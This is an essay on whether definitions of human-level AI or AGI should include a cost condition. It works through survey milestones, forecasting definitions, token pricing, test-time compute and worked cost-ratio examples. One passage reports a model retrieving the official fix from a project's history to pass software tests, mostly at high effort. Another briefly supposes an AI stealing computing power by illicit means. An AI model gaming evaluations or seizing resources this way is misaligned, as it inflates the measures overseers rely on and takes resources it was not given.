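# Whether cost-efficiency belongs in the definition of human-level AI

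## What "human-level AI" means and what it costs to run

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do approximately everything a human can do. Researchers, companies and forecasters treat it as a milestone, often under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI). They estimate when it will arrive and argue about whether it already has, but they do not agree on whether the term implies anything about cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, asked whether an AI that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year is "human-level", or whether it has to cost about what a human costs. Ten billion dollars would pay 100,000 people $100,000 each, so a machine at that price could be a major scientific achievement without replacing any workers.

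Price also matters to the definition when AI's work is worse but cheaper. AI Impacts imagined machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts at a very low price. If those machines do not count, AI could displace all human workers without ever being "human-level". If they do count, the definition needs a limit on how much worse the work can be, because buyers already prefer the output of many ordinary machines to handmade work. Requiring AI to take over every job can also be too strict, because a few diners who insist on human waiters would keep AI from meeting that requirement but make little difference otherwise.

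### At any cost, or at human cost

Katja Grace (2015) distinguished two meanings of "human-level AI" in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, a short post for AI Impacts. One is a machine that replicates human cognitive behavior at any cost, and the other is a machine that does so at the price of a human. Grace thought the first could plausibly come years before the second and should arguably be much less exciting economically. Grace wrote that people often imagine the two arriving together, seemingly because they don't distinguish between them.

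AI Impacts distinguishes human-level AI at any cost from human-level AI at human cost. The first can also run at any speed, so a machine that takes a year to do an afternoon's work still qualifies. The second must be as cheap as a person and usable in the same situations.

The two meanings suit different questions. AI Impacts treats the any-cost meaning as relevant to how people will respond to human-level AI, and to whether such a system would use illicit means to acquire resources and cause destruction. A single working machine is enough to raise either question. A government may react to a demonstration that no business could afford to repeat, and a system that steals its computing power does not pay the market rate. The human-cost meaning is the relevant one for AI replacing people in the labor market, very fast economic growth, and legitimate AI development ramping up into an intelligence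 explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. All of these require many buyers, and an employer will keep a worker if the AI replacement costs ten times the worker's salary. Eleven years later, Grace (2026), in *AI*, still reasoned along these lines, arguing that until recently useful cognitive labor came from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to scale up, and that AI industrializes the supply.

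It is hard to say how long the gap between the two milestones would last. AI Impacts observed that few applications cost more than ten times as much to run as a human, which suggests a short gap. But some do cost more, and an early system might also work so much more slowly than a person that it would be expensive per job even at a tolerable hourly price. The gap also depends on how fast the price falls. To compete with a worker who costs $100,000 a year, the ten-billion-dollar machine has to become 100,000 times cheaper. That takes about seventeen years if its price halves every year, and five if its price falls tenfold every year.

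Grace also objected that "human-level" suggests an even match between machine and human skills, which will probably never occur. Machine skills develop at different rates, so the first system with the full set of human skills will be far past human level at many of them, as computers have long been at arithmetic.

### Training cost, running cost and the price of a token

The systems at issue today are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and instructions for other software. Training cost is what a developer spends once to make the model. Running cost, which is the cost AI Impacts asked about, is what someone spends each time the model does a task. The training cost per task falls as the model is used more. A training bill of $1 billion adds $1,000 to each task if the model does a million tasks, and $1 if it does a billion. The running cost per task doesn't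 fall in this way, because every new task needs its own computation.

Customers usually pay for AI models by the token. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A million tokens fill about 1,500 A4 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on one of the strongest public models. Providers charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. Fable costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Opus 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, costs half that, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Fable reads a file of 100,000 tokens and writes a reply of 10,000, the customer pays 80 cents for the input and 40 cents for the output,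 or $1.20 in total. The same exchange costs 60 cents on Opus.

Real jobs are harder to price because nobody knows in advance how many tokens they will take. Agents now do much of the work. These are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. At each step, the software sends the record of the job so far back to the model, and the provider bills that record as input again, with a steep discount for the parts it has stored. When Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at its highest setting on a set of nine tests, the model processed 28.3 billion input tokens and produced 275 million output tokens, a ratio of about 100 to 1. The average task cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes.

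A model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more per task. Franzen reports Anthropic's figures for FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real software project. Fable averaged $6.72 a task at its High setting. Opus, at half the price per token, averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for nearly the same score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* similarly claims that the company's models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

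Customers can now pay more for faster output. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly at double the rate. AI Impacts' any-cost meaning of human-level AI sets aside both cost and speed.

### How more computation buys a higher score

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it answers, as opposed to the computation used to train it. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes two ways to increase test-time compute, both of which cost money every time they are used. The model can reason for longer before it answers, or it can make more attempts and combine them.

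The effect of the second method, making more attempts, is easier to quantify. If each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. A model with a 10% chance per attempt has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99.5% chance in fifty. The total cost rises in proportion to *n*.

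*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tried this on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, each with an automatic test that shows whether a repair works. A cheap model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, had up to 250 attempts at each fault, while two stronger and more expensive models of the day had one. In the table, the cost per fault is the paper's price per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts.

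| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults repaired | Cost per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 1 | 15.9% | $0.007 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $0.036 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 56% | $1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $0.17 |

The first and third rows show the same DeepSeek model, but the third has three and a half times the score and 250 times the spending. The gain is much smaller than the simple formula would suggest. If every fault were equally hard, as that formula assumes, a model that repairs 15.9% on the first try would repair over 99% within thirty. But some faults are far harder than others, and extra attempts on those mostly fail. Bay and Yearick prove that when the chance of success varies from problem to problem, the formula evaluated at the average chance gives an upper limit on real results.

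More attempts also help only if there is a way to pick out a good one. Tests can do this for software fixes and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs, but most work has neither. On a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts by a small model from 100 to 10,000, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a second model as judge, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Bay and Yearick explain that voting stalls because it settles on the model's most common answer, so when that answer is wrong, more attempts only make it more likely to win.

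Brown and colleagues note that, with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing will eventually produce every right answer. A random letter generator would also meet that standard. A meaningful definition of human-level AI "at any cost" therefore has to require that the system select the right answer, not just produce it somewhere among its attempts. For much human work, spending more money is not yet enough to achieve that.

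### One model at many prices

When Grace wrote in 2015, the distinction concerned a hypothetical machine with a single price. Reasoning models made it practical. These are language models trained to write out lengthy working before the answer, and customers pay for all of this working even though most of it is hidden from them. Across the runs in *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), the hidden working accounted for a median 94.7% of the money spent on generated text. Providers now sell the amount of working as an adjustable "effort" setting, typically with steps from low to max. One model therefore has several prices and several scores. This drew wide notice in 2024, when OpenAI's o3 got two scores on the same puzzle test at very different levels of spending.

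In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on four tests, changing only the effort setting. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every level, its mean cost rose from $0.27 at the lowest reasoning level to $1.24 at the highest, with no gain in tasks solved. Across all the models and tests, the highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on such tasks. Turning reasoning off did not always save money. With it off, one model took about four times as many steps and cost 4.6 times as much as it did at low effort.

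Higher effort usually raised the total score, but not always. On a test of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at the second-highest setting and 73 at the highest, gaining five and losing eight. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so a drop this small may be due to chance, but others have found the same pattern. *SWE-Serve* (2026) tested five models at five effort levels and found that cost rose consistently with effort but scores did not. Franzen reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task at Max, over six times its cost at High, and scored lower than it did one step below Max.

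Some of the improvement from running a model at higher effort does not reflect skill at the task. On one software test, the project's history contained the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest effort. After they removed the history and restricted web access, the model's score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

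How a buyer uses a model also changes the price. Sun and colleagues started every task at the lowest effort setting and raised it only after a check caught a failure. This matched or beat the highest setting for every model and cost less for most of the proprietary ones, though it again needs a reliable check. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks and suggests that anyone tempted by the max setting probably wants a bigger model. The score in a launch announcement and the price a typical customer pays may therefore be for different settings or different models.

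Whether a model can do a job often depends on the budget for running it. A definition of human-level AI can fix that budget in advance by limiting cost. Without a limit, the definition uses the model's best score at any setting, and the best-scoring setting is not always the most expensive one.

### Three families of definition

Under human-cost definitions, an AI is human-level only if it does the work at a human's price or below. One example is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a survey milestone reached when machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers. Any-cost definitions require only that AI can do the work, at any price. METR's *AGI* gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical AI at least as capable as people at the great majority of mental tasks, with no condition on price. A third group of definitions treats efficiency as part of intelligence itself,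 measured by how little experience, or how few moves, a system needs to master something new.

The ten-billion-dollar machine fails under the human-cost definitions and passes under the any-cost ones. Its annual bill does not settle whether it passes under the efficiency definitions. Those depend on how many examples a machine needs to learn something new, such as a game, and that number could be three or three million whether the machine is expensive or cheap to run.

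## Definitions that require machines to be cheaper than workers

The best-known definitions that require machines to be cheaper than workers come from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The largest survey covered in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) had 2,778 respondents. Some estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would do so for every job.

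### The wording of the two survey milestones

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone about tasks, is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore any part of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, as it is for a juror, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to jobs. An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply" than human workers, and FAOL is reached when every occupation is fully automatable. The definition includes the same instructions about jurors and feasibility.

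"Unaided" excludes teams of people and machines. If one accountant with an AI does the work of five, four jobs are gone, but the AI still fails the definition because it needs the remaining accountant. A machine also fails if a person has to check its output, which could keep many machines from meeting the definition for a long time. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification becomes the limit on growth. If a machine drafts a contract for $2 and a lawyer charges $300 to check it, the checked contract costs $302.

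A definition that covers "every task" includes physical work, so robots would have to rewire houses for less than electricians charge. A single task that machines can't do is enough to delay the milestone. The definition also doesn't specify which workers the machine has to undercut. A machine that costs $10 an hour costs less than a clerk in Zurich but more than one in Dhaka. On a strict reading, it has to cost less than the cheapest competent worker anywhere.

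"Better and more cheaply" requires a machine to beat workers on both quality and cost. A machine that only matched a worker on both would be human-level at human cost as AI Impacts describes it, but it would not be HLMI. A machine that diagnosed patients far better than any doctor but cost 5% more would not be HLMI either.

The phrase "feasibility, not adoption" excludes the time it takes for laws, contracts and habits to adjust to a working technology. But it makes the price harder to determine, because the price of a machine that nobody has built is an estimate. The wording also doesn't specify whether that price includes development. If it cost $1 billion to automate a craft with forty practitioners, the finished machine might cost pennies to run, but nobody would recover the $1 billion.

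Some respondents may have missed the instruction about adoption. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offered this as one possible reason why respondents placed FAOL about seventy years after HLMI. The cost clause can't explain that gap, since both milestones' definitions include it.

The survey omits the cost clause when it asks about 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get a machine to do it within a year, at any cost. "Feasible" therefore included a cost limit only when the survey asked about all tasks together. Retellings of the results also tend to omit the clause. The abstract by Grace and colleagues shortens HLMI to unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, repeats the short version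 and treats the survey's answer as a date for AGI. A reader who sees only that version would think machines could reach HLMI at any cost.

### Cost as a share of a budget, or as profit

The AI Futures Project's milestones limit cost without mentioning wages. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) defined a "superhuman coder" for the group's *AI 2027* scenario. A company has one if it could use 5% of its computing budget to run thirty times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must also complete the coding tasks in AI research, on average, thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer.

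This is a demanding standard. Suppose a lab has 500 engineers and spends $20 billion a year on computing. To meet the definition, it must be able to run 15,000 agents for $1 billion a year, and together they must do the work of 450,000 top engineers. That comes to about $2,200 per engineer-year, less than any engineer would accept.

In the later model, the AI Futures Project switched to a milestone with what it calls a weaker efficiency requirement. An "automated coder" replaces a project's whole coding staff and may use 5% of the project's computing. It only has to be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. At the imaginary lab, the same $1 billion now has to replace only 500 people, so the automated coder can cost up to $2 million a year per person replaced, which is several times an ordinary engineer's salary.

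Lifland and Jurkovic chose 5% because they expected AI companies to devote roughly that share of their computing to automated research by then. The limit is therefore a guess about how much computing a lab would be willing to use, and it rises with the lab's computing budget. A system that needs more than 5% of one lab's computing could still qualify as an automated coder at a lab of the same size with ten times the computing.

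The same group's broadest milestone short of superintelligence limits the quantity of computing. A "top-human-expert-dominating AI" must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at the same time, using half of the country's AI computing. AI Impacts' ten-billion-dollar machine would not qualify, because nobody has the computers to run millions of copies of it.

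Lifland and Jurkovic also compared the cost of AI directly with wages. They based part of their forecast on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and borrowed a rule called "human cost parity" for judging when AI has mastered it. For each task, the AI's computing may cost no more than a human's wages for doing the task equally well. Unlike HLMI, this rule allows the two costs to be equal.

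Tom Davidson's work on the speed of AI progress, for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as AI that "could readily perform ~100% of cognitive tasks". By "readily", Davidson means that an organization could hand the task to AI at a profit after less than a year of engineering and reorganizing. Whether this is profitable depends on more than whether the AI costs less than a worker. A machine that is 5% cheaper fails the test if retraining everyone around it uses up the saving, and one that costs more can pass if the worker is impossible to hire and the job is worth enough.

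### Economic definitions with no price

Other definitions are based on work but leave out what the machine costs. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson measured progress as the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. "Acceptably" is a lower standard than the surveys' "better", and the fraction gives partial credit, whereas HLMI is all or nothing. A machine that nobody could afford to hire can still pass, because the test is only about whether the machine can do the job.

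OpenAI's charter, from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to the HLMI definition without its cost requirement. "Highly autonomous" corresponds to "unaided", "most" to "every" and "outperform" to "better". "Economically valuable" describes the work, so it doesn't limit the machine's cost. The charter doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than a worker, though a reader could argue that a system which does a $100 job for $1,000 hasn't outperformed anyone in an economic sense. A separate agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a profit threshold instead.

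*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the most detailed recent thresholds. It models an economy in which people and copies of an AI form competing firms. Each person or machine has a level of competence in several skills, such as coding and writing, and a level of coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a firm grows.

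In their worked example, "minimal AGI" is at least as competent as the average person working alone, and at least as good at coordinating, but is not better than the best human at every task. "Supercompetent" AI is better than every human at every task. "Supercooperative" AI coordinates so well that output per copy keeps rising however large an all-AI firm becomes, which never happens in human firms. Superintelligence is better than every human at every task and at coordination, and its firms have the same unlimited gains from size.

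None of the four thresholds depends on price. The rent for one copy of the AI is a separate number in the model. But the economic results depend on the AI being affordable, so Imas and colleagues assume that some all-AI firm can make a profit even at a very small scale.

The table takes a machine that does everything a worker does, and does it better, but costs ten times the worker's wage.

| Milestone | Condition on cost | Does the machine pass? |
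|---|---|---|
| HLMI and FAOL | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| Superhuman coder | 5% of a lab's computing for thirty times as many agents, each thirty times as fast | No, at any realistic budget |
| Automated coder | 5% of a lab's computing for the whole coding staff | Yes, if the lab is rich enough |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Half of US AI computing for any 10% of remote jobs | Yes, if that much computing is enough |
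| Davidson's AGI | Profitable within a year | Usually not |
| Nilsson's employment test | None | Yes |
| OpenAI's charter | None | Yes |
| Minimal AGI | None | Yes |

### The argument from consequences

The main argument for a cost clause is short:

1. A milestone should mark the point at which large consequences begin.
2. AI replaces workers and speeds up growth only once it is cheap enough.
3. So the milestone should include cost.

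The first premise fits how people use these milestones, since governments and employers want to know when AI will affect them. On Substack, Alex Imas described the DeepMind thresholds as defined by how they transform the economy, even though the formal definitions refer only to capabilities.

AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, and that a company's announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses or policymakers. This partly supports a cost requirement, since it suggests that capability alone is the wrong thing to measure. But the price of machine work also falls gradually, and at different rates in different jobs, so a price threshold may not mark a sudden change either.

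The model by Imas and colleagues can produce both patterns. In one run, they improve the AI's task skills, and the number of human specialists in a mixed firm falls smoothly to zero. In another, they improve its coordination, and all twelve specialists keep their jobs until all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human ones, then lose them at once. The drop is steep partly because the model's specialists are so alike. Real workers differ much more in skill and pay, which would spread the losses out. Imas and colleagues say their scenarios are not forecasts.

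The word "begin" is another problem with the first premise, because HLMI requires machines to beat workers at *every* task and so marks the end of the process. Employers could replace most of the workforce before HLMI arrives if workers were still better at a few tasks. In work for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts more weight on the period between AI that is below human level but already hugely impactful and AI that reaches human level. A milestone meant to warn of large consequences needs to fall near the start of that period, and adding a price to HLMI doesn't move it there.

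The second premise is strongest for ordinary jobs, where an employer can keep the worker until the machine is cheaper. The sudden job losses in the DeepMind model happen at that point, and they also show that capability and cost are hard to separate. The rent for a copy of the AI stays the same throughout that run, but the cost per unit of work falls because better coordination makes each copy produce more.

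The case for requiring machines to be cheaper than workers is weaker for AI research, where talent may be the scarce input. A lab that has already hired every top engineer it can find might pay twice an engineer's salary for an equally good machine, especially if it can run ten thousand copies. AI Impacts associated the runaway improvement of AI by AI with human-level AI at human cost, at least where developers pay for their computing legally. The definition of an automated coder suggests a looser condition, that the lab can afford the machine. The difference would matter if the first capable systems are expensive. Lifland and Jurkovic report Jurkovic's best guess that the first systems with a superhuman coder's abilities will cost ten to a hundred times too much to compete with a human engineer by the hour. Jurkovic also thought it plausible that developers would keep costs low all along,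 in which case the cost requirement would hardly change the date when the definition is met.

AI can also have large effects before it replaces workers. When minimal AGI enters the DeepMind example, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wages fall 30%, from 4.15 to 2.90 in the model's units. Wages for the coordinators, who are weak at the tasks but good at making teams work, fall 46%, from 2.41 to 1.30. The AI can cause these cuts without outperforming the human teams, as long as it is cheap enough to add to the supply of what they sell and so lower the price. A milestone defined by layoffs would miss this loss of pay.

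So a weaker version of the second premise holds. Price matters to all of these effects, but the relevant price often differs from a worker's wage.

This is a problem for the conclusion, because a single cost requirement can't mark several thresholds. A machine that costs $10 billion a year might alarm a government. At $1 million it might transform an AI lab, at $50,000 it might replace office workers in rich countries, and at $3,000 it might do the same in poor ones. If "human-level" means "cheaper than a worker", the label will come too late to mark the first two thresholds and, depending on the worker, too early to mark the last.

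Defenders of the clause can reply that a milestone should be tied to one named consequence. FAOL is about jobs, and the automated coder is about replacing a lab's programmers. Once the consequence is chosen, it makes sense for the definition to include the price that would bring it about. The AI Futures Project takes this approach. It says it has basically abandoned the term AGI in favor of more precise milestones, though it still uses the term to refer loosely to the whole group.

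I think this reply works for milestones such as FAOL, but it supports only part of the original conclusion. It shows that cost belongs in a milestone for replacing workers, but it doesn't show that cost belongs in the meaning of "human-level AI", a term people also use when they worry about what a single expensive machine might do.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second premise, because something can be necessary for a consequence without being part of the milestone. Replacing doctors also requires a change in the law, but HLMI is deliberately defined by feasibility, which leaves the law out. Anyone who defends including price needs a reason to treat it differently. The best reason available is that price depends more on the technology, while the law depends on the country. But the two aren't fully separate, since licensing and liability insurance also affect price. Forecasters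 could also keep capability and price as two separate numbers, as Imas and colleagues do.

### A slightly worse service at a tenth of the price

The hairdressing machines that AI Impacts imagined are a problem for HLMI in particular. Suppose a human haircut costs $40 and a machine's costs $4. A typical customer would pay up to $60 for the human cut but only $50 for the machine's, because it is slightly uneven. The customer therefore gains $20 from the human cut and $46 from the machine's. Nearly everyone switches, and most hairdressers lose their jobs. But the machine's haircut isn't *better*, so hairdressing is not a fully automatable occupation and neither HLMI nor FAOL has arrived. A definition that includes cost in order to track the replacement of workers would therefore not count this case.

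Counting whatever buyers prefer at the going price would fix this problem but include too much. AI Impacts noted that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so by the standard of market value a microscope might be "super-human". Nilsson's "acceptably" is a better criterion because it sets a minimum quality, which the haircut meets, and still requires the machine to do the hairdresser's job. With a price limit added, the employment test would count the machine as a replacement, as it should. Somebody would still have to decide what is acceptable, and the standard would be much stricter for surgery than for haircuts.

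For some work, the problem disappears. If an AI writes slightly worse software than a programmer at a tenth of the price, the buyer can spend some of the savings on longer reasoning or more attempts. When a reliable test can pick out the best attempt, the result may be both better and cheaper than the programmer's. This doesn't work for haircuts, because a customer can't get several and choose the best.

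### An AI that becomes human-level because wages rise

Suppose an AI can do every job a little better than people can, and costs $60 an hour. Workers cost $50 an hour, so the AI isn't HLMI. If a labor shortage then pushes wages to $70, the AI qualifies, even though it hasn't changed. It would stop qualifying if a recession brought wages back to $50.

In the DeepMind model, six coders working without writers earn 1.49 each. When six writers join the economy, each coder's pay rises to 4.13, although none of them codes any better. A machine copy of a coder that rents for 3 would therefore cost more than a human coder before the writers joined and less afterwards.

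Making a machine's intelligence depend on workers' wages is absurd, which is a good reason to keep wages out of any definition meant to describe the machine. The dependence is less absurd in a milestone about replacing workers, because employers would start buying the AI if wages were $70 but not if they were $50.

The more serious difficulty is that AI itself changes wages. When machines compete with people, pay may fall until people are worth hiring again. In the DeepMind example, human specialists still have work just past the threshold of superintelligence because their pay has adjusted to what they can produce next to the AI. An AI that beats every person at every task could therefore fail to qualify as HLMI because it costs more than a worker. Restrepo (2025) reaches a related result, that as computing grows, wages converge in the long run to the value of the computing needed to reproduce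 the same work. A worker would then cost about as much as the equivalent machine, so machines would not clearly do the work "more cheaply," even though labor's share of the economy had shrunk toward zero.

A fixed comparison date avoids this. The AI Futures Project defines its automated coder and its expert-dominating AI by what they could do if they appeared in the present day, before affecting pay or the supply of computing. A definition of HLMI could likewise use wages from a chosen year, adjusted for inflation, as the comparison for the machine's price. Employers would find that comparison less useful as real pay moved away from the fixed wage, because they compare the machine with the worker they could hire today. The survey wording doesn't specify a year, so two respondents could imagine the same machine at the same price and disagree about whether it is HLMI.

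## How to compare the cost of machine work and human work

The cost ratio is the cost of one accepted piece of machine work divided by the cost of the same work done by a person, so the machine is cheaper when the ratio is below 1. Calculating it takes six numbers even for a simple job, and people who agree about what the machine can do may disagree about several of them.

### Building the cost ratio

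Each time a model attempts a task, the buyer pays for its tokens and for someone to check the result. If the result is bad, the buyer has to pay again. A model that succeeds 60% of the time needs 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, attempts per success on average. So:

machine cost = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking one attempt) ÷ success rate

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without a separate term for checking. Under this formula, a model that never succeeds has an infinite cost, however cheap its tokens are. The paper assumes that a qualified expert is nearly always right, so it calculates the human cost as the wage multiplied by the hours.

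Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $60 an hour, or $240. An AI attempts it by writing 3 million output tokens at $50 per million, the list price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). Each attempt costs $150, ignoring input tokens, plus $30 for checking. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time, an accepted result costs (150 + 30) ÷ 0.6 = $300. That is 1.25 times the human cost, so the AI fails a definition that requires it to cost no more than a person. If the token price halves, an accepted result costs $175, or 0.73 times the human cost, and the AI passes.

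Halving the token price cuts the total by less than half, because the cost of checking stays the same. Even if tokens were free, checking would cost $30 ÷ 0.6 = $50 per accepted result. This minimum rises as the success rate falls. Below a success rate of 12.5%, checking alone costs more than the worker's $240, so the machine can't be cheaper at any token price.

The time spent checking AI work matters most when the job itself is quick. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested AI models on real faults in software belonging to METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities. The software's maintainers needed 3.5 minutes on average to judge an attempted repair, and they could make some of the repairs themselves in five minutes. If one of those quick repairs took the average time to judge, a model would have to succeed more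 than 70% of the time to save the maintainer any time. Easier repairs were generally quicker to judge, so the true figure is probably lower. Hiring someone cheaper to check may not help, because contractors took eight minutes per attempt and their scores agreed with each other much less than the maintainers' scores did.

The formula also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always failed adds cost without producing a success.

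A buyer can avoid this by letting the AI try each task once and giving its failures to a person. In the example with the halved token price, the checked attempt costs $105, and 40% of the time the buyer also pays the worker $240, for an average of $201. That is more than the $175 from the formula but less than $240. In both cases, the machine saves money if one checked attempt costs less than the success rate multiplied by the human cost. A ratio below 1 therefore indicates a saving even when retries never work, although the saving is smaller.

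Human workers also fail sometimes, and an employer has to include those failures in the cost. On one set of METR's tasks, 286 of about 460 attempts by skilled professionals counted as successes. Kwa and colleagues excluded the failures when they estimated how long the tasks take, partly because their payment scheme had encouraged people to give up early. If the worker in the example succeeds 90% of the time and also needs a $30 check, the human cost is (240 + 30) ÷ 0.9 = $300. This equals the AI's cost at the original token price, so the ratio is exactly 1.

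### What a cost clause has to specify

A cost clause has to specify whose wage and whose hours to use. Kwa and colleagues used $143.61 an hour, the average pay of a mid-level Google engineer. At that wage, the four-hour task costs $574 when a person does it, so the machine is cheaper at $300. Employers also pay more than the wage. If payroll taxes and office space add $18 an hour to the original $60, the human cost is $312, slightly more than the machine's.

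Hours can vary even more than pay. Contractors who didn't know METR's software took five to eighteen times as long as its maintainers to make the same repairs. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, which at $143.61 an hour comes to $12 and $194. If an AI made the repair for $50, it would cost much less than the contractor but about four times as much as the maintainer. METR says its task times are similar to those of a new hire or freelancer, so a company with experienced staff should expect a higher ratio of AI cost to human cost than in METR's data.

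The machine's price can also vary with the seller and the harness, the software that feeds a model its task and manages its memory. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting ...*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list price per token was twice as high on the marketplace OpenRouter as it was directly from Anthropic. The harness changes the number of tokens the model uses. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra's run on one puzzle test cost $19,000 with one harness and $26,000 with another.

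The list price may also be above or below what the provider spends on chips and electricity. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker cares only about the list price. But a definition that uses list prices could count a machine as human-level only because investors are covering the provider's losses. A definition meant to describe the technology should use the provider's true cost, though outsiders can rarely learn what it is.

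Whether to count training cost is a similar choice. At the halved token price, the machine saves $65 per accepted task, so it would take more than 15 million tasks to recover a $1 billion training bill. Leaving out this bill makes the comparison uneven, because a worker's wage partly repays the cost of an education. But once the model exists, the training money is already spent and doesn't affect whether the next task is cheaper to do by machine. A clause therefore needs to include training cost if it is about whether automating the work was worth the investment, but not if it is about replacing workers with an existing model.

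Prices also depend on how many buyers there are. Today's price is what one company would pay for one more task. If a model could replace ten million office workers at that price, their employers might want more chips than exist, and the price would rise until some employers kept their workers. Applying a cost clause to a whole occupation therefore requires the price at that scale, which nobody can look up. The AI Futures Project's milestone for AI that dominates human experts deals with this by limiting the share of American AI computing that the system may use.

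The ratio leaves out speed. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A company whose website is down may prefer a one-hour repair for $300 to a four-hour repair for $240. A clause can set a time limit or put a price on delay, but the definition of HLMI does neither.

Finally, the clause has to specify whether the machine must be cheaper on average or on every task. Suppose people do ten tasks for $240 each, and a machine does nine of them for $24 each and the tenth for $1,200. The machine is cheaper on average, since its total is $1,416 against $2,400 for people, a ratio of 0.59. But it doesn't meet the definition of HLMI, which covers every task. If the machine can't do the tenth task at all, its cost for that task is infinite, and so is its average cost.

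The table shows how much some of these choices change the worked example.

| Version of the example | Machine cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $300 | $240 | 1.25 |
| Worker also fails 10% of the time and needs checking | $300 | $300 | 1.00 |
| Employer pays $18 an hour on top of the wage | $300 | $312 | 0.96 |
| Worker earns $143.61 an hour | $300 | $574 | 0.52 |
| Token price halves, buyer retries failures | $175 | $240 | 0.73 |
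| Token price halves, worker does the failures | $201 | $240 | 0.84 |
| Tokens are free | $50 | $240 | 0.21 |

### Measured cost ratios

Some measured ratios of machine cost to human cost are tiny. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates the cost of ranking researchers' requests to use a large scientific facility. Human review costs about $54.90 per proposal, while a language model compares two proposals for less than half a cent. For a typical round of 30 to 70 proposals, the model costs 0.12% to 0.29% as much as the reviewers. The ratio rises with the number of proposals because the model compares every pair, so its cost grows with the square of that number. At around 20,000 proposals, the model would cost as much as the reviewers.

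*Artificial Effort* (2026) tests models on the kind of work that online platforms pay people to do in experiments. The two most accurate models got 82.5% right for less than $0.25 a task, and a smaller model got 78% right for $0.03. Dividing cost by accuracy gives up to $0.30 per correct result for the best models and about $0.04 for the smaller one. All three cost a fraction of what a participant would earn, but the extra 4.5 percentage points of accuracy can make a correct result nearly eight times as expensive.

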